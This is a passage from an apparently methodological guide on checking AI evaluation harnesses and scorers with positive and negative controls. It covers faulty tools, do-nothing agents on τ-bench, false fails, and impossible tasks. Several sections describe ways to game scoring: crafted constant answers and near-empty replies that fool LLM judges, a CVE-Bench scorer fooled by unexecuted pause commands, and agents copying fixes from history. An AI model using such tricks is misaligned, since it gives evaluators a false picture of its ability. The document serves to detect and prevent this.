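The creators then read the remaining failures. They accepted answers on eight tasks that the scorer had misjudged because of rounding, vague questions or a valid method they hadn't anticipated. They removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer at its web address. The score rose again, to 95%, and the two remaining failures looked genuine. The change of harness had therefore raised the score about twice as much as the corrections to the scoring. The Claude Code run also cost less than the earlier runs. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists it at $87, and the two CORE-Agent runs that scored 42% at $153 and $169.

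Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, so neither harness was better for every model. The creators weren't sure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be partly chance. Even so, the table shows that last year's model can be a misleading positive control. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, the best result there, so the harness would have looked sound and the newer model's 42% would have looked like a real decline in ability. When a new model scores below its predecessor, it is worth trying a different harness before believing the result.

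Positive controls can go out of date. The creators had solved the task with the missing dataset by hand when they built the benchmark, but it later became impossible. Testers therefore need to rerun reference solutions in the same week as the test. Rereading failures is also risky because it can only raise a score. Testers who reread failures should also reread some passes, because scorers can wrongly pass a response, as when τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

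### Reproducing a published score

A tester can also check the whole set-up at once by running a model whose score on the same benchmark is already public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, did this when it began tracking models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares CAIS's results with the developers' own. CAIS ran OpenAI's models both in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and in Terminus-2, the plain terminal it uses for every model on its public dashboard.

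| Model | CAIS, in Terminus-2 | CAIS, in Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

In Codex, CAIS's scores for all three models were within four points of OpenAI's, which is close enough to exclude any large fault in the tasks, the scorer or the connection to the models. All three scores were lower than OpenAI's, possibly because of a small difference in set-up. A gap of 3.7 points counts as a successful reproduction only if it falls within the margin that the testers set in advance.

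In the Terminus-2 column, the Claude scores match Anthropic's fairly well, so the harness evidently works for those models. But GPT-5.4 nano lost almost fifteen points when it moved from Codex to Terminus-2. CAIS wanted a uniform harness for fair comparisons, which is reasonable for a leaderboard. However, a tester who used this column to find the most that GPT-5.4 nano could do would badly underestimate it.

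This control also depends on the published score being right. CAIS found that agents with command-line access could look up the correct fix in the project's saved history or download it from the internet, and it blocked both routes before making the comparison. If a developer's score included passes obtained in these ways, a set-up that blocks both routes should score lower. A set-up that leaves them open and has a faulty tool could still match the published score, because passes gained by copying fixes could offset those lost to the tool.

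What this control does catch, and the others mostly miss, is a problem in how the testers run the model itself. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe several such "silent bugs", which lower a model's performance without producing an error message:

- The server may use the wrong chat template, the hidden markers that separate the system's instructions from the user's words. A model trained on one set of markers can do much worse with another.
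- Two software libraries may have different default settings for how randomly the model chooses its next word.
- The server may do its arithmetic at a different numerical precision, which can tip a borderline choice and send a long answer in another direction.
- If a prompt is too long, the server may drop the end of it without warning, so that the model never sees the question.

A reference solution can't reveal any of these problems, because no model runs. Copying a string between files probably won't either, because the prompt is too short for the server to cut and a slightly degraded model can still copy a string. Reproducing a known score works better, because the score comes from hundreds of difficult tasks, on which a modest loss of ability would show. For a new model with no published scores, testers can run the same questions through the developer's service and their own server,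 then compare the results. A quicker check for lost text is to put a random word at the end of a prompt as long as the longest real one and ask the model to repeat it.

### When a model fails an easy task

Failing an easy control is weaker evidence of a broken harness than it may seem, because even a model that can prove theorems sometimes gets easy tasks wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Under the strictest measure, which gave credit only if a model got all four variants right on every try, the same five averaged 86%, and the best of them reached 92%.

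All five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they didn't lack the ability. A faulty harness probably didn't cause the failures either, because Kelly and colleagues used single questions with no tools to rule that out. So capable models do sometimes fail easy tasks because they are inconsistent.

The 86% does not estimate how often a model will fail a typical positive control, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers thought the failure would look absurd. The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, most of them visual. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image,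 and 23% involved miscounting objects. To check whether an image viewer works, designers of controls should ask the model to read a large printed word rather than count mugs.

A positive control needs a pass mark that allows for occasional errors by the model. Suppose a model gets easy text tasks right 97% of the time, and each result is independent of the others. If the testers give it ten such tasks and require ten passes, they will stop a sound test about one time in four. If they accept eight out of ten, the false alarm rate falls below one in 300. They would still catch a tool that didn't work at all, because the model would score zero. But an intermittent fault that spoiled one task in ten would go undetected nearly nine times out of ten with the lower pass mark, so the testers need another way to check for such faults.

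Testers can narrow down the cause of a failed positive control by repeating the task and giving it to a second test-taker. This could be another model, run in the same harness, that has reliably passed the task elsewhere.

| Model under test | Second test-taker | Likeliest cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 of 10 | Fails 10 of 10 | The apparatus | Run the steps by hand until one breaks |
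| Fails 10 of 10 | Passes 10 of 10 | The model, or a mismatch between it and the harness | Move the model to another harness |
| Fails 3 of 10 | Fails 3 of 10 | An intermittent fault in the apparatus | See whether the failures share a machine or a time of day |
| Fails 3 of 10 | Passes 10 of 10 | Probably the model's inconsistency | Repeat both more often |

The last row includes "probably" because ten repeats are too few to be sure. If both test-takers were equally likely to fail, all three failures would come from the model under test about one time in ten. With thirty repeats each and nine failures, all nine would come from that model only about one time in a thousand. The repeats should also vary the wording and the file names, as the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* do. A model can make the same mistake every time it reads a particular phrase, and testers who never change the phrase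 could mistake this for a broken tool.

The second row is the hardest to interpret. A weak model that keeps garbling its JSON will fail every time in Terminus-2, while a stronger model passes. Moving the weak model to a harness with a more forgiving format would probably fix these failures. Whether to blame the test or the model depends on what the testers want to claim. If they are assessing a product that ships with that harness, the failures should count against the product, because customers will meet them too. If they want to claim that the model can't help anyone break into a computer network, the failures should not count, because an attacker can also change the harness.

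## Tools that do not do what they report

A reference-solution run can pass even when one of the tools does nothing, if the tool reports success and the scorer accepts that report.

MedAgentBench tests AI agents on simulated patient records. Half of its 300 cases ask the agent to look something up, and the other half ask it to take an action, such as adding an entry to a record. When the agent sends a write request to do this, the harness checks that the format is valid and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark changes the record. The scorer then searches the log for that reply and checks the contents of the request. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traced the scoring of all 150 action cases. In 60 of them, the scorer relies entirely on the log. In the other 90, it also reads the patient's record,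 but still judges the write from the log and never checks whether the record changed.

This design was deliberate, and the benchmark's paper describes it. Success rates on the action cases range from 0% to 71.33% across twelve models, and they measure whether an agent composed the right request. That is worth measuring, but the agent is not told that its requests have no effect. A careful agent that checks the record will not find its change, and may send the request again or report a failure. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test, avoids the problem by giving each task its own health-record server, where, according to its paper, write requests create medication orders, referrals and appointments.

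In a test of dangerous capability, the same fault can produce a false fail. If the upload tool in a hacking task returns "file uploaded" but uploads nothing, the model's attack fails because the file is missing, yet the log shows only successful calls. Models often miss such faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the tools of an agent benchmark and tested six models over 1,920 trials. The models treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported nonexistent problems at a rate of 26.8%. Asking the models to check after every call did not close the gap between the two detection rates.

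### Turning a tool's description into checks

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the claims in a tool's documentation and replies as a contract. A person, or a model following instructions, turns each claim into a clause that a computer can check. Clauses cover what must be true before the tool acts, what it should change, what it should leave alone, which arguments should have an effect, and which reply counts as success. If a clause quotes the documentation, a program checks that the quotation appears there.

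One of their examples is `refuel_data`, a tool in tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the same family as τ-Bench. The tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line and bills the customer for it. The check works like this:

1. The tool's description includes the condition "Line status must be Active". The matching clause requires the tool to return an error for any other line and to change nothing.
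2. The checker builds a fresh copy of the environment and saves a snapshot of its state.
3. It searches the snapshot for a case that breaks the condition, and finds a customer whose line is suspended.
4. It calls the tool and asks for 40 GB on that line.
5. It saves a second snapshot and compares the two.

The tool should have refused to add the data, but it replied that it had "Successfully added 40.0 GB of data". The added data on the line rose from 0 to 40 GB, and a new bill for $80 appeared. The code contains the check, but someone had commented it out, so it does not run.

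The checker also makes ordinary calls that meet every condition, and sets of calls that differ in only one argument. Each clause is labelled "conforms", "violates" or "untestable", and each violation belongs to one of six classes.

| Defect class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but makes none of the promised changes | MedAgentBench's write requests |
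| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts when it should refuse | Adding data to a suspended phone line |
| Ignored argument | Changing an argument makes no difference to the resulting state | A car-rental tool that repeats the end time in its reply but never stores it |
| Partial effect | Some of the promised changes happen and others don't | A cancelled flight booking whose seats stay taken |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls leads to a state that should be impossible | None found in a published benchmark |
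| Reset leak | Resetting the environment doesn't restore its starting state | None found in a published benchmark |

### What the audit found

The main audit covered 34 tools that are meant to change something: 19 in tau2-bench, seven in AgentDojo (a security test for agents), five in MM-ToolSandbox (a test that includes images) and three in MedAgentBench. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven tool defects and also confirmed that the MedAgentBench scorer relies on the log. Each benchmark had at least one defect that contradicts something the agent can read.

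The researchers later examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something, and at least five did not match their descriptions. This gives a better idea of how common such defects are than seven in 34. That figure is not an estimate of how common they are, because the researchers included tau2-bench and MedAgentBench after finding defects in them.

The researchers chose twelve of those 25 tools as a blind test before auditing any of them, and found one new defect in that set. The description of a tool for cancelling calendar events states that the event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tool only marks it as cancelled, and both tools that list events still return it.

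That was the only defect the checker found in code that nobody had already suspected. The researchers had found seven of the main audit's eight problems by reading the source code, and the eighth with a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns without running the code. Across the wider set of tools, the scanner flagged 14 of 17 known faulty places and raised nine false alarms, but the researchers had based several of its rules on faults they already knew about. For a tester with only an afternoon, reading the tools' code is probably the best use of the time.

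### Controls for the checker itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 defects in the real tools as positive controls for their checker. The checker caught 11 and missed 33, and the other seven ended in errors or could not be tested. For 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the defect but none of the checker's calls exposed it. Some of those 29 changes may have had no effect on the tools' behaviour.

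With sensitivity this low, a verdict of "conforms" is weak evidence that a tool works, just as one null result from a depression trial is weak evidence that a drug is ineffective. Seventeen of AgentDojo's 25 tools received that verdict, so the researchers report "at least" five defective ones.

The checker looked much better on false alarms until the researchers tried negative controls, cases that resemble defects although nothing is wrong. All 25 flags it had raised on planted defects, across the real tools and a small practice environment, were correct, but it also flagged two of the five negative controls. In one, it used a tool to set the number of bags on a booking to the number already there. Nothing changed, so the checker reported that the tool had ignored the argument. In the other, it gave a hotel-booking tool the same date in two formats and reported the same defect when the results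 matched. Of the remaining three controls, one received a clean "conforms" and the checker couldn't test the other two. The researchers had written down a prediction for each control, and three of the five were wrong.

### Why no reference solution exposed the fault

The reference solutions for 1,120 of tau2-bench's telecom tasks all make the same `refuel_data` call on an active line, so the missing check makes no difference. Reference solutions are generally weak at exposing missing safeguards because they follow the rules, and a missing safeguard has no effect until someone breaks one. Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed five of these solutions with the original tool and with a repaired one, and the scorer's verdicts were the same with both.

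In the airline tasks, the scorer runs the reference solution through the same tools as the agent and compares the two final databases. If the cancellation tool fails to release seats in both runs, both databases contain the same error and still match, so the scorer does not detect the fault.

The researchers therefore built a path that would trigger the telecom fault in each of the 1,120 tasks. They kept the reference solution but suspended the line just before the refuelling call and resumed it just after.

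| Version of the refuelling tool | Constructed paths that passed |
|---|---|
| Original, which accepts a suspended line | 1,120 of 1,120 |
| Repaired, which refuses | 0 of 1,120 |

The scorer gave full marks when the tool billed a customer for data on a suspended line, and failed the run when the tool correctly refused. This is probably because the scorer checks for the added data, which is absent if the tool refuses.

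These numbers don't measure how often the fault affects real scores, because the researchers designed every path to trigger it. How often an agent would take such a path by itself is unknown. The researchers also tried a version that suspended the line without resuming it. In that version, 808 tasks failed with either tool because leaving the line suspended broke other requirements, and the repair changed the verdict on only 312. Resuming the line avoided this problem.

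Scoring from the final state instead of the log would solve only part of the problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer that gives credit only if the required change is present in the environment, whatever the agent claims. It would reject MedAgentBench's unwritten records but would not detect the refuelling fault, because the data was added.

### When a simplification is acceptable

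Every simulated environment leaves things out, so testers need a way to tell a reasonable simplification from a defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification is acceptable if and only if the tool description given to the agent discloses it. A note in a research paper or a code comment doesn't count. When the code and the description don't match, maintainers can change either one.

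In MedAgentBench, the harness checks write requests but does not carry them out. One sentence in the prompt would be enough to explain this, but it would also reveal that the patient records aren't real, which could change how the model behaves. In a test of dangerous capability, it is safer to repair the tool.

The rule is harder to apply to two shortcuts in tau2-bench's airline tools. The tool that changes the flights on a reservation doesn't update the flight database, as noted in a code comment. The agent is never told that the database will be updated, so the researchers don't count this as a defect. The tool that cancels a reservation doesn't release the seats. In one check, no seats were free after a cancellation that should have left three. The code writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that the agent never sees.

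The researchers count the seats as a defect but leave them out of their headline results, because the clause rests only on that log line, which the agent can't read. Applied strictly, the rule would seem to excuse both shortcuts. That is hard to accept for the seats, since most people would expect a cancelled booking to free them, and an agent that cancels to rebook could find the flight full. Testers could treat what ordinary users take for granted as part of the description, but people will disagree about what that includes.

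### What transcripts show about tool failures

A common way to look for tool problems is to read transcripts, the full logs of what a model wrote and what the tools returned. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The models had a command line, a Python tool, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and one for submitting answers.

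The tools themselves showed few signs of trouble in UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Every model called every tool, and the harness could read all but a negligible number of calls. The models' use of the tools was a bigger problem. The harness required a tool call in every message, but two agents made one in fewer than half of their messages. Another model called the submission tool about 85 times per attempt (60,000 calls in 710 attempts), largely to submit refusals. UK AISI could not tell whether fixing these problems would have helped the models solve more tasks.

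Errors in using tools are more common elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which they accounted for more than half of all failed tasks. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists phrases and events worth searching for, such as "command not found", timeouts, denied permissions and output that is cut off.

All of these signs depend on the tool producing a visible error, so a search for them would find nothing wrong with MedAgentBench's "executed successfully". *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a commercial system in which an agent mistook a saved error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures. Someone who knows what the answer should look like may notice such a fault in a transcript, but testing the tool directly is more reliable.

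### A minimal tool check

Testers can check the tools before they run any model. They should call each tool through the harness, exactly as the model will, because the connection between two working parts can be faulty. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, makes this point and recommends testing at deployment and periodically afterwards.

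The check should also run with the model's permissions. In Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, file operations use the sandbox's default user unless the tester names another. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, that default may be an administrator, so a check could succeed where the model's call would fail.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, publishes a set of sandbox tests, including one that confirms a file write with a separate command. For tools that change something, a fuller check could have six steps:

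1. List what the tool's description promises: the changes it makes, the requests it refuses and the arguments it uses.
2. Save the state of a fresh environment, make one ordinary call, and save the state again without using the tool. The promised changes should appear, and nothing else should have changed.
3. Repeat the call from a fresh copy with one argument altered, and do this for each argument. Choose values that must lead to different results, to avoid the false alarms over bags and dates.
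4. Make one call that breaks each stated condition. The tool should return an error and leave the state as it was.
5. Reset the environment and compare it with the first snapshot.
6. Replace the tool with a dummy that returns the usual success message and does nothing, then repeat step 2 and run the reference solution on a task that needs the tool. Step 2 should now fail, and the scorer should reject the solution.

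The sixth step is a negative control for both the check and the scorer. MedAgentBench's scorer would fail it because the benchmark's write tool is already a dummy that reports success without writing anything.

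## Do-nothing agents and the errors of scorers

A scorer has two error rates. Its false-pass rate is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it credits, and its false-fail rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. A scorer can have high overall accuracy even when one of these rates is high.

After several rounds of repairs to Harbor-Index, Harbor's developers had a model reread all 1,414 runs and decide again what each verdict should have been. The model worked inside each task's own environment and had the reference solution.

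| | Deserved to pass | Deserved to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passed the run | 134 | 9 |
| Scorer failed the run | 39 | 1,232 |

The scorers were right in about 97% of runs, mainly because most runs were plain failures. They wrongly passed 9 of the 1,241 runs that deserved to fail (under 1%) but wrongly failed 39 of the 173 that deserved to pass (23%). The 23% probably overstates the scorers' faults, since the 39 include runs spoiled by broken infrastructure.

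Few testers can afford to reread every run, but controls can check for both kinds of error more cheaply.

| Submission | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Fail | A scorer that counts inaction as success |
| Random or constant text | Fail | Answers that are easy to guess, or a judge that rewards form |
| Every possible answer at once | Fail | A scorer that looks for the right answer and ignores the rest |
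| Several correct solutions that differ wherever the instruction leaves a choice | Pass | A requirement that the instruction never stated |

### A do-nothing agent on τ-bench

The best-known do-nothing result comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025). The paper presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on a study of 17 popular benchmarks and the team's own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer gives a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

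Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Six included something that could serve as a reference solution, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, published the score of a trivial test-taker (a search engine).

τ-bench tests whether a customer-service agent follows a company's rules while it talks to a simulated customer. One of its airline tasks works like this:

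1. The customer asks the agent to cancel a flight and refund the ticket.
2. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse.
3. The scorer compares the final database with the one that a correct agent would leave behind. A correct refusal changes nothing, so the scorer expects the original database.
4. On some tasks the scorer also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text. This task has none.

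An agent that returns nothing passes any task that requires the database to stay unchanged, without reading the rules or the ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It did better on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better still, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also passed tasks where the required text was copied from the database or was as short as "4".

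τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task on every one of several tries, a measure meant to expose unreliable agents. Requiring more tries does not lower the do-nothing agent's score, which stays at 38% because the agent does the same thing every time.

The 38% overestimate of performance that Zhu and colleagues report applies only to an agent that does nothing. A competent agent that checks the ticket and refuses deserves to pass, and subtracting 38 points from its score would be unfair. Both agents leave the database in the same state, so until the scorer improves, testers should report these tasks separately from the ones that require a change.

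One fix is to require evidence of the work, such as a lookup of the booking and an explicit refusal. Another is to pair each task that the agent should refuse with a similar one that it should carry out. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, uses such pairs and reports how often an agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always refuses passes the first task in each pair but fails the second, so its paired score is zero.

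### Whether later versions fixed it

The makers of τ-bench have since corrected many individual tasks, but the rule that lets a do-nothing agent pass still applies to the airline tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring in two releases of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The October 2025 release still judged airline and retail tasks by the final database and any required text. The March 2026 release kept this rule for the airline tasks. For 112 of the retail tasks, it added a check in which a model compares the conversation with written statements, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements to check.

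*𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of a further expansion, reports fixes to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, and tighter scoring criteria. Many of these changes came from an audit by Amazon, and Anthropic contributed several others. They may have changed how many tasks a do-nothing agent can pass, but it will still pass any airline task that expects an unchanged database and requires no text.

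Cleaning up a benchmark may not remove this fault, because the people doing it may be looking for others. Princeton University's leaderboard offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. The stated reasons for excluding the rest include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's own rules, vague instructions and flight dates that have already passed. A task with none of these problems can still pass an agent that does nothing.

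### Constant answers and model judges

When the scorer is a model, an empty or meaningless answer can pass because the judge misreads it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with "null models", which give the same answer to every question. One of their targets was AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judging model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 and picks the better one. Constant answers that only asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time, but one crafted to make the judge misread the layout of its own prompt had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

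That attack was deliberate, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) later discovered a flaw by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model using a judge that compared the model's answers to a reference solution. The answers shrank to a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and a colon. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1%.

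To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on negative controls. They took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller of the two retrained judges passed none of the near-empty answers on those questions and still agreed closely with human markers. On another set of questions, the larger one still passed an answer consisting of a single comma 5% of the time. The researchers kept the ten test answers out of the training data. This was essential because a judge that has memorised its controls will pass the check whether or not it has improved.

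More recent judges resist constant answers better, though not completely. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed strings, some meaningless and some crafted to manipulate the judge, and the judge rejected more than 90% of each type. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judging models against 15 kinds of attack and found that no model family withstood them all. Since results vary so much between judges, testers should test the exact judge and prompt they will use on blank and constant answers.

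### Correct work that scorers reject

False fails often come from a requirement that the task's author took for granted. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that compares a program's printed output with a stored text ending in a line break. Suppose the instruction is to print the total of a list of prices, and the total is 42. A program that prints "42" with no line break follows the instruction, but the scorer rejects it. Running the task author's own solution would not reveal the error, because that solution prints the line break.

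Two studies from 2026 tried to find out how common such faults are.

In a study from May, Wang and colleagues had a model inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the model read the instruction, the environment and the scoring code, then listed any problems and rated them as minor or major. It found a major problem in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where most answers are numbers, and highest in tests of safety and alignment (42.2%).

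These figures are rough. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The model also misses faults, finding only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The 25.7% includes overly lenient scorers, vague instructions and missing software, so it is not a false-fail rate. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10%, but removing hard tasks for any reason would raise an average.

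*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, from July, measured false fails more directly by examining 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models from different companies reviewed each run, including its screenshots, without seeing each other's verdicts. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks |
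|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

In total, 15.3% of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault. One WebArena agent correctly listed which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book, but the scorer marked its answer wrong. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery. The samples are small, so the rates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain. The verdicts also depend on whether the reviewers can see screenshots. Without them, one reviewing model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

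The 10.7% is the share of recorded failures that were wrongly recorded, which differs from the share of correct attempts that the scorer rejected. Suppose there are 100 attempts and no false passes. If the scorer passed 40 attempts and 10.7% of the other 60 were false fails, it rejected about 6 of 46 correct attempts, or 14%. If it passed only 10, with the same 10.7% rate, it rejected about 10 of 20 correct attempts, or half. A scorer can therefore have a low error rate among recorded failures and still reject many of the correct attempts, especially when few attempts succeed.

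Selecting for difficulty concentrates these faults, as the construction of Harbor-Index shows. Harbor's developers began with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that leading agents passed in at most 6 of 18 attempts. A scorer that rejects correct work makes its task look hard, so faulty tasks are more likely to survive this cut. In GAIA2, for example, a judge failed agents for harmless differences in the order of events, and in SkillsBench the scorer compared correct answers with out-of-date spreadsheet values. After the first cut, a model read each remaining task and its records and rejected all but 307. Fourteen human reviewers and a senior panel cut these to 100, and repeated repairs left 82.

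Testers can look for such faults before running any agent by changing the reference solution only where the instruction leaves a choice, such as the line break, the order of a list, the wording of a message or the method of calculation. Every version should pass. A hacking task may also have more than one valid outcome, since an attacker who can't read a database may still be able to shut it down, and Zhu and colleagues advise that scorers accept every outcome that counts as success. Checking that valid solutions pass is the most valuable test of the scorer for testers who hope to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a faulty scorer can record a real success as a zero.

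Loosening a scorer to accept these variants can also make it accept wrong answers. A scorer that searches for the right answer anywhere in a reply will accept a correct answer surrounded by extra words, but it will also accept a reply that lists every possible answer. It may even accept one that contains the word "not". Testers should therefore rerun the negative controls after every such change.

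### What a clean do-nothing run proves

If an empty submission fails every task, the scorer does not reward inaction on those tasks. This rules out only the simplest kind of false pass. AlpacaEval's judge, for example, gave almost no wins to plain constant answers, but a constant answer crafted to fool it could easily win.

The same limit applies to tests of hacking. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack websites with known security flaws. One form of attack makes a database pause so that the attacker can infer its contents from the length of the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%. An empty attempt would not have revealed the flaw, because it leaves no pause command in the log and the scorer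 would have correctly rejected it. A query containing the command where it has no effect is the control that exposes the flaw.

Graded negative controls extend this idea. Testers prepare a series of wrong submissions that come progressively closer to a right one, and see where the scorer starts to give credit. For a hacking task that ends with submitting a secret string, the series might be:

| Wrong attempt | What a pass would show |
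|---|---|
| Submits nothing | The scorer credits inaction |
| Submits an invented string in the right format | The scorer checks only the format |
| Describes the security flaw but never exploits it | The scorer accepts a claim in place of the result |
| Submits the real string after finding it in a file the testers left behind | The scorer ignores how the agent got it |

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used graded controls on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Its tasks ask an agent to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates, and submit the result with a short report. The scorer gave 0.987 out of 1 to both the correct records and a set of entirely invented ones. A submission with no records and a tidy report still scored 0.648. When the researchers paired the correct records with a report that contradicted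 them, the score fell by 0.398. Invented data deserves a much larger penalty than a contradictory report, but this scorer gave it none.

A further control, a simple script with no language model, scored 96.8 out of 100 on the benchmark, while the best two models scored 97.5. The harness was retrying failed downloads, removing duplicates and submitting the records, which left the models almost nothing to do. No submission to the scorer could have revealed this fault. Zhang and colleagues then gave those jobs to the models and scored the submitted records against the true ones. The scores of eight models now ranged from 0.974 to zero. In a comparison of seven models, correcting only the scorer left them all tied.

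Plausible but wrong solutions are the hardest negative controls to write, and often the most informative. One task in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, was to make a curve-fitting function ignore missing values. The right method is to drop a data point if either of its coordinates is missing. One agent's patch instead dropped missing values from each column separately. If the third point lacks its first coordinate and the seventh lacks its second, the columns still have equal lengths but the values no longer match up. The benchmark's test removed both coordinates from the same points, so the patch passed. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that agents can pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the problem.

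Testers can produce such cases by making versions of the reference solution that each violate one stated requirement. If a version passes, the scorer isn't checking that requirement. Scorers that give partial credit should also give higher scores to better work, so a half-finished solution should score lower than a complete one.

The errors that people invent may differ from those that models make, so it helps to add failed attempts from real runs. People must then judge whether each attempt failed, and they do not always agree. In the study of computer-use agents, the two human groups gave the same verdict on 86% of the runs they both reviewed, a set chosen to include all the disputed cases. A disputed attempt makes a poor control because, if the scorer passes it, nobody can tell whether the scorer made a mistake.

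## Impossible tasks: what a pass reveals

An impossible task is one that no one can pass while following its instructions. Testers use such tasks as negative controls because a pass means that something other than an honest attempt produced the score. This holds only if the task really is impossible, and people use the word "impossible" for four different situations.

| Kind of impossibility | Example | What could still produce an honest pass | Sound negative control? |
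|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Name an even prime number greater than 2 | Nothing | Yes |
| Within the instructions | Follow a written specification, when the scorer demands an answer that the specification rules out | Nothing, if the instructions put the specification first | Yes |
| With the information or budget given | Find a password that appears in none of the files supplied, in at most 50 commands | Outside knowledge, a good guess or a quicker method | No |
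| Merely unsolved | Prove a conjecture that nobody has proved | A better test-taker | No |

A task that contradicts itself is impossible for any test-taker, but a task that is impossible only for lack of information or budget may become possible for a more capable one. A model may remember the missing document from its training, guess a weak password from the file names, or need ten commands where the testers expected a hundred. The puzzle that asks for a secret string that isn't on the machine is therefore a sound control only if the string is long and random and the rules forbid looking for it elsewhere. A random string of 16 letters has about 4 × 10²² possible values, so testers can ignore the chance of a lucky guess.

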